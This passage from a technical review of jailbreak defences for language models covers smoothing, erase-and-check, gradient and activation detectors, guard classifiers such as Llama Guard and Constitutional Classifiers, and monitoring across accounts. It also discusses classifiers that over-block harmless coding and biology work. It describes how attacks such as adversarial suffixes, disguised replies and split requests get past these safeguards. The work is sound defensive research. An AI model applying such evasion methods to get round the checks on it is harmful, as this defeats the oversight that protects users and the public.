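2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a successful jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies that agrees with it.

The random changes apply to the whole prompt because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. With more than six copies, the GCG success rate fell below 1% on both models. Two copies reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

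Fluent attacks were harder to stop, probably because the meaning of a sentence can survive changes that destroy a string of nonsense. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts, by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues had designed SmoothLLM for suffixes, so PAIR was a fair test of how it handled an unfamiliar type of attack. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

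Running the model $N$ times takes roughly $N$ times as much computation per request. It can also reduce accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. They report that it protects about as well, but it is hard to see how, because if the changes had disabled an attack, the rule as described would answer the original prompt with the attack intact.

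The method also depends on its judge, as *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out. When Robey and colleagues changed too many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this as a successful jailbreak. *Smoothed Embeddings* adds noise to the numbers that represent each token instead of changing the characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random character changes can leave a model unable to understand ordinary questions, so it uses changes that preserve the meaning.

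SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the probability that it loses the vote is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time and a vote among 11 copies stops it 98.8% of the time. To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it works if fewer than $k$ of its characters change and fails otherwise. Real suffixes fit this assumption only approximately, and a fluent attack may not fit it at all. The guarantee therefore covers only $k$-unstable suffixes, and a defender cannot tell whether a new prompt contains one.

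Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, a method guaranteed to detect certain attacks. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, sends each shortened version to a safety filter, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter would have flagged on its own, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the method must flag the prompt. This holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix.

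The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check was guaranteed to flag 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, because the filter flagged 92% of them without a suffix. It passed 97% of safe prompts. With a small classifier trained for the task, it was guaranteed to flag 100% of the harmful requests and passed 98% of safe prompts. The guarantee does not cover a harmful request rewritten as a story, because the rewrite does more than add tokens to a request the filter flags.

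The cost depends on where the extra tokens might be. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 200-token prompt.

| Position of the added tokens | Growth with prompt length $n$ and limit $d$ | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, up to 20 tokens | $d$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere, up to 20 tokens | $nd$ | About 4,000 |
| Scattered anywhere, up to 3 tokens | $n^d$ | About 1.3 million |

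Checking each additional version also raises the chance of a false alarm, because deleting words can make a harmless question look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a". To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in the classifier's training data. They also built a faster variant that checks a random 30% of the versions. It still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it doesn't carry the guarantee.

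### Gradients

GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, and a defender can use them to examine a prompt. GradSafe, which researchers introduced in 2024, asks how the model's weights would have to change to make an agreeing reply more likely. The answer is a gradient with one number for each weight. GradSafe keeps the weights most relevant to safety and compares the pattern with a reference pattern $g$ from known unsafe prompts. In simplified form, its score is

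$$s(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x),\, g\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss for the agreeing reply and $\theta$ stands for the selected weights. A score near 1 means that the prompt pulls on those weights in much the same way as the unsafe examples. In their 2026 paper on chatbots for clinical training, Nguyen and colleagues note that GradSafe works on an existing model without further training.

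Gradient Cuff, also from 2024, looks at the chance of a refusal. Its "refusal loss" is

$$\phi(x) = 1 - \Pr[\text{refusal} \mid x]$$

which is low when the model is likely to refuse. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the method, a low refusal loss combined with a steep gradient suggests that something is pushing the model away from refusing. A question about bread has a refusal loss near 1, and small changes to its wording leave it there. For a jailbreak, a small change might bring the refusal back. Gradient Cuff thus measures much the same fragility as SmoothLLM, but through the probability of refusing instead of a vote on finished replies.

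Neither GradSafe nor Gradient Cuff depends on the text being improbable, so both could in principle catch fluent attacks. Both need more computation than a perplexity check. GradSafe needs access to the model's weights and an extra backward pass, which typically takes longer than reading the prompt. Gradient Cuff has to generate repeated replies to estimate the chance of refusal and its slope.

GradSafe did poorly on unfamiliar attacks in independent tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. An adapted version caught only a fifth of the attacks on Llama 3 8B with the false positive rate limited to 1%, though a version tuned by GradSafe's designers might do better.

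### Probes and distance from normal activity

A linear probe is the simplest way to read a model's activations. If $z$ is the list of activations at one layer, the probe multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} z + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by subtracting averages.

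A probe needs very little computation. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it performs 4,096 multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs billions of operations for each token. This makes probes attractive for deployed systems, but using one requires access to the model's internals. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a probe trained mainly on plain harmful requests caught about twice as many attacks as GradSafe at the same budget. That is a fairly good result for attack types absent from its training, but the probe still missed most of the attacks.

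A probe can detect a difference only if its training examples contain it and the model represents it. Some persuasive jailbreaks make a model represent a harmful request as harmless, so a probe for harmfulness may have no signal to detect.

The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how unusual a point is, needs no examples of attacks. The developer records activations for harmless traffic and computes their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The distance of a new prompt's activations $z$ from normal is

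$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose a model has only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A prompt that gives 1.5 for both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. A prompt that gives 1.5 and −1.5 is at the same straight-line distance from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 6.7 because the two activations normally rise and fall together. A detector that checked each activation separately would flag neither prompt.

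Real layers have thousands of activations, which makes $\Sigma$ hard to estimate. With 4,096 activations, it contains about 8.4 million distinct values. If there are fewer harmless examples than activations, the matrix has no inverse, so developers have to compress the activations or add a correction. The distance then takes little computation.

The method learns only what is normal, so its training includes no attacks of any type. It will miss an attack that produces ordinary-looking activations.

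### Comparing layers

A model processes a prompt through many layers, so a detector can examine the activations at several of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe two methods from 2025. HiddenDetect, which needs no training, measures how closely the activations at different layers resemble those linked to refusal phrases. JBShield checks for two concepts, toxic content and manipulation, and flags a prompt only when both are active. In principle, harmless role play should pass because it lacks the toxic content.

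In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks on Llama 3 8B at a 1% budget. Jailbreaks often work by suppressing signs of refusal, so a detector that relies on those signs may miss the ones that succeed. MTK, which also works layer by layer, did better but still missed most attacks.

Detectors can also monitor attention, because an injected instruction can draw the model's attention away from what the user asked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests of an attention-based detector on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, using automatically generated injections in emails. At a threshold that produced a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 87% of injections with gibberish suffixes and 69% of those from an attack that writes fluent text. It caught many more of the fluent injections than a perplexity filter would,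 but lost many of those detections at a stricter threshold. An external guard classifier did better on the same data, with no false positives.

In February 2026, Kadali and Papalexakis published a layer-by-layer study of eight open models. Three were base models without safety training: GPT-J-6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Three were related models trained to follow instructions, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The eighth, Mamba-2.8B, has an architecture that does not use attention.

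For each layer, they recorded the output of the layer and of its attention heads, or the nearest equivalent in Mamba. With $N$ prompts, $T$ tokens per prompt and $d$ activations per token, this gives a block of $N \times T \times d$ numbers. They approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

Here $b_{tr}$ describes where pattern $r$ appears in the text, $c_{kr}$ describes which activations it involves, and $a_{nr}$ is its strength in prompt $n$. A 100-token prompt has 409,600 activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and this step reduces them to 20 numbers. A small classifier then uses those numbers to label the prompt as a jailbreak or harmless. The method adds little overhead, and the underlying model needs no further training.

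Kadali and Papalexakis drew the prompts from a public set of labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The classifiers had high F1 scores (a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught) in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards. On average, jailbreaks changed the overall strength of the activations very little. The differences were small and confined to particular places, so a detector that measured only total activity would probably miss them.

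Kadali and Papalexakis plot F1 scores across the model's layers. They do not give a conventional detection rate or a false positive rate, and they do not explain which prompts they held out when computing the scores. A high F1 score on a balanced test is also a poor guide to precision when attacks are rare.

The classifier worked even on base models, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. Kadali and Papalexakis take this as evidence that jailbreaks produce a consistent pattern of internal activity regardless of the model's training. But that pattern may only reflect the style of the prompts. Most of the jailbreaks were role play or orders to ignore the rules, and a difference in tone or length could be enough to separate them from the harmless prompts. A comparison with a classifier that uses only the text would help settle this, but the study does not include one.

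In a separate experiment, the researchers used the classifiers to stop jailbreaks, so the results are not detection rates. They used the classifiers to find layers with a jailbreak probability above 0.7, then skipped those layers while the model wrote its reply. They tested this on the Llama model without refusals, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Skipping the layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left 94 of the harmless replies intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and left 92 intact.

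The researchers counted a garbled reply to a jailbreak as a success for the defence, and they do not report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked with every layer in place. They call the 200 prompts held out, but the jailbreaks came from the same collection as those in the training data. Neither the test prompts nor the training data included GCG or PAIR attacks. The experiment therefore tests the defence only on new examples of a familiar type of attack.

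### A detector for one narrow use

Anomalies are more informative when normal use is narrow. A medical student interviewing a simulated patient is supposed to talk about medicine, and so can go off topic in a way that a user of a general-purpose chatbot can't. Nguyen and colleagues studied this setting using 158 conversations from a training platform called 2-Sigma.

Six people rated each of 2,302 student messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers trained four small language models, each to predict one of these ratings from the text, and then trained several classifiers on the four predicted ratings. A reviewer can see which rating caused a flag, which is rarely possible with a probe. The language models have at most about 110 million parameters each, so they take little compute to run, but collecting the ratings took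 a lot of work.

The system was tested on 11 conversations (281 messages) kept out of training. The most precise classifier, a random forest, caught 50 of the 61 jailbreak attempts (82%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other messages (7.7%). When it used the human ratings instead of the predicted ones, it caught 90% of the attempts and its precision rose from 75% to 80%, so some of its errors came from the predicted ratings.

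In cross-validation on the training conversations, the same classifier had a precision of 91%. Most of the drop to 75% in the test probably reflects a lower base rate of jailbreak attempts rather than a failure to generalise. The published scores imply that about half the messages in cross-validation were jailbreak attempts, compared with 22% in the test conversations. They also imply a false positive rate of about 9% in cross-validation, slightly higher than in the test. However, the share of attempts the classifier caught fell from 90% in cross-validation to 82% in the test.

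Nguyen and colleagues use "jailbreak" broadly to include unprofessional or off-task messages that would be harmless elsewhere, so their results provide little evidence about attempts to obtain dangerous information. They held out whole conversations from training, but not particular kinds of misuse, and all their data came from the platform's first evaluation.

Even in this narrow setting, unusual messages and misuse did not always coincide. The classifiers flagged friendly remarks with no medical content, such as "Good for you." They missed a student who asked a simulated patient whether there were any clowns in the family. They also missed students who asked the system for answers they were supposed to work out themselves, because such requests are professional in tone and medically relevant.

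## Classifiers trained to recognise harmful exchanges

A guard classifier learns to recognise the exchanges its developer wants to block, whereas some detectors infer an attack from side effects such as odd text or unusual activity. To build a guard classifier, the developer writes a policy, collects examples labelled under that policy, trains a model on them and chooses a threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. The classifier can fail if the policy is vague, the examples have gaps or the threshold is badly chosen.

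### Llama Guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described an early open-weight guard built at Meta. Existing tools for moderating online posts each applied a fixed policy, and none distinguished a user's requests from an assistant's responses. The Llama Guard policy described what was unsafe in each of six categories, including sexual content, criminal planning, and violence and hate.

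The researchers took the opening messages from an existing set of conversations, had a Llama model write cooperative and refusing replies, and asked Meta's red team to label every prompt and reply. They used three-quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs to train Llama 2 7B and kept the rest for testing. The data included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

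The classifier receives the policy, a conversation $x$ and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score,

$$s(x) = p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy}, x)$$

and block the exchange when $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

Since the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model. To make the model follow whatever policy it receives, Inan and colleagues varied the policy during training. In some examples they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", so a model that merely reacted to violent words would get those examples wrong. On two public moderation tests, Llama Guard matched or beat the tools available in 2023. But its training data included only the first message of each conversation, so it was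 not trained on attacks that escalate gradually.

It is hard to say which open guard model is best now. The *Safety-Flag* comparison tested only four, on one set of items, and none was best at both avoiding false alarms and catching harm.

### A constitution and synthetic examples

Labelling by hand is slow, and a change of policy can make much of the work obsolete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used language models to write the examples instead. They worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with nearly every step. Their method has four steps:

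1. Write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. Have a model with no training in refusal write requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Translate and paraphrase the examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks.
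4. Train the classifiers on the results, together with harmless requests collected from contractors.

The harmless categories are essential, because a classifier that saw only harmful chemistry might learn to flag the whole subject.

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and is also trained on prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold, so it has to predict from an unfinished reply whether the full reply will be harmful.

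The training labels apply only to whole replies, which makes this prediction hard to teach. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ converts scores into probabilities, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on the prediction

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t}\,\sigma(z_k)$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, each token's own score counts. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system works in use: once it has stopped a reply, a lower score on a later token cannot restart it. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then affect the classifier's weights.

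### Red-teaming the first generation

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to seek answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant obtained six such answers across all their reports.

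The prototype was far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude's public website. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer beyond half the detail, which was enough for payment. However, many high-scoring answers were long and padded with tangential material, so the automatic grader probably scored them too high.

In one report, a programming error caused what initially seemed to be a universal jailbreak. The system sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Even a good classifier offers little protection if the surrounding software still delivers the text it flags.

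To find out which parts of the defence mattered, the researchers reran a sample of the participants' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training, 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low because participants had often changed a question so much that the model's response no longer answered the original. At least on these prompts, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did.

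Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They assumed that at each step of a long process, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The real protection would probably be weaker, because an attacker could try again or fill some gaps from textbooks.

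For a second version, they built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and expanded the list of harmless categories. They adjusted the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the system's refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unguarded model's.

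This version covered only chemical weapons. In a test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues put the improved system's false positive rate at about 1.74% with the prototype's broader constitution, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how much the policy covers.

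Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Two conditions made the attackers' task easier. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them. The demonstration still showed that people could find a universal jailbreak within days.

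### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request across innocent-looking material and had the model reassemble it. In the other, they had the model disguise its reply, for example by referring to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Checking the reply together with the prompt can reveal that the flavourings stand for reagents, which the reply alone does not show.

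Like many other jailbreaks, such disguises usually make the model less competent. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference is concerning because attackers could look for a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in the context of the prompt as the reply is generated. Their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they did not need a new training method. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair, whose output classifier had been a smaller model.

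The table compares this system with the earlier pair and with two later designs. Compute figures are for the classifiers alone, relative to the pair. An attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an undefended model gives.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Refusals of real traffic |
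|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teams found two high-risk attacks on the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, less than half the rate for the earlier pair of classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000. These counts are small, and if the exchange classifier had been as weak as the pair, the red teams would have found about four attacks on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. However, the guarded models also changed between tests, and later the questions and rewards did too.

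The most serious attacks became rarer too. Four of the 13 attacks on the pair got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail or better, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

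$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If $c_2$ is the second classifier's compute per exchange, the average was about $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2 = 0.43c_2$, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore have saved little. The researchers needed a first stage that used almost no compute, so they used a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the guarded model.

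The probe also has to judge unfinished replies. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. If training applies each exchange's label to all its tokens, the probe learns to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and then giving the averaged score $\bar z_t$ at each position a weight of

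$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore barely affects training, and the probe can still score it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the most suspicious passage gets the most weight, so the probe learns not to flag it. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents one odd token from triggering a block.

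On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their results agreed more closely. The test set was static, and none of the attackers had been trying to fool the probe.

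In the production system, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 28 times less than the original pair of classifiers, which it replaced. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Red teams spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk attack, but none that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's.

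All these figures come from Anthropic, which also wrote the questions and built the grader. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers do not normally repeat experiments of this size.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop suggests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation in the 2025 paper. In the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The main advance is the reduction in computation. Because serious attacks are so rare, most blocked requests are probably still harmless.

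A bounty programme tests a classifier only against the people who join. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system has received fewer test queries than the cascade did, and researchers have developed an automated attack on this family of classifiers.

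### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of its 2025 documents on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines the conversations that are. The first check is simpler than Anthropic's, which looks for signs of an attack.

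A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, but a topic filter also sends harmless questions, such as biology homework, to the second stage. An attack that disguised its subject could avoid that stage. This summary does not show how often either happens.

Google has released ShieldGemma, an open-weight guard model, and published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which reports a test of a guard classifier on prompt injections. Neither the model nor the paper shows how well the filters in Google's own products work.

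### Dual use and Claude Fable 5

Defenders and attackers in cybersecurity often need the same help, whereas few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent. The published policy for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sorts cyber requests into four categories. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that uses such a weakness.

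| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, removing stolen data, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
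| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, security training | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Two of the boundaries between these categories are clearly defined but hard for a classifier to apply. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a conversation cannot prove either. The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws depends on what other models can do, so the same request can move from one category to the other when a competitor's model catches up.

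Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by deliberately setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose seriously harmful requests score at least 0.8, and rewording can lower any score by up to 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would miss a harmful request reworded to score 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would catch it, but would also block a programmer's innocent question about login code that scores 0.45. An attacker who reworded that question to get it past the classifier would only get harmless help. The margin therefore makes major jailbreaks harder to find and minor ones less serious.

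Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed this fallback in at most 5% of sessions, though the share was presumably higher among programmers and security staff.

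Those users complained quickly. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Secure coding is in the benign category, which the classifiers are supposed to allow, so Suiche's complaint is evidence that the classifiers were making mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, not just applying a strict policy.

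Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. If so, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers to block something that posed little extra danger.

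Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and useful research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

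In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research.

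According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the interventions were a major complaint among developers, and Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said they were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released in September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* quotes the company as saying this was partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore came from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation that it had deliberately kept the safety margin wide because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and that the safeguards were still more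 likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early count found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. The lower count can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers had started to miss attacks.

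## Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A finished jailbreak may get past every classifier because the attacker kept revising it until it did. The failed versions are easier to detect. An attacker who needs 300 tries to find a working prompt may trigger a classifier on 60 of them, and those 60 flags stay in the provider's records. Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) recommends it because the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack produces many flags during development.

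### Stateful detection on image classifiers

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) develops monitoring across queries for online services that label images. To make such a service mislabel a picture of a dog without visibly altering it, an attacker with black-box access sends thousands of slightly different versions and watches how the label changes. Each version looks ordinary on its own, but honest users rarely send thousands of near-copies. A stateful detector, which stores earlier queries, can detect this repetition.

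Their detector uses a small neural network $E$ to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It stores these for every user and compares each new image $x$ with the 50 most similar ones already stored, $x_1$ to $x_{50}$:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i)\rVert$$

If the average distance is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The provider can then close the account and clear its history.

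Chen and colleagues measured the detector's success by the number of detections before an attack worked, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker would lose. One attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, and another averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Both always succeeded eventually, so the detector would force an attacker to use many accounts but did not prevent the attacks. Both triggered about one detection per 51 queries, the maximum rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything. When the researchers altered the attacks to avoid detection, the altered versions still averaged between 82 and 609 detections, though most succeeded less often.

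The false positive rate is less convincing. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images in a standard collection if they arrived in random order. Real users don't send pictures in random order, and a photographer who uploads a burst of 60 nearly identical shots could look like an attacker. A looser threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of these detectors can achieve.

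The detector also cannot detect an attack that someone builds on another model and submits only once, and a monitor for language models would miss a transferred suffix for the same reason. A Best-of-N search, which submits thousands of near-copies of a prompt, is much more like the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied.

### Counting flags on one account

A provider can also simply count how often its classifiers flag each account. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 queries should get 0.5 flags on average. If the flags are independent, the chance of getting ten or more is

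$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-0.5}\,0.5^k}{k!} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 2 in 10 billion. Even among ten million such users, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that anyone reached ten flags by accident. An attacker whose queries trip the classifier 5% of the time would reach ten flags after about 200 queries. Counting can therefore turn a classifier whose individual flags are mostly wrong into strong evidence about an account.

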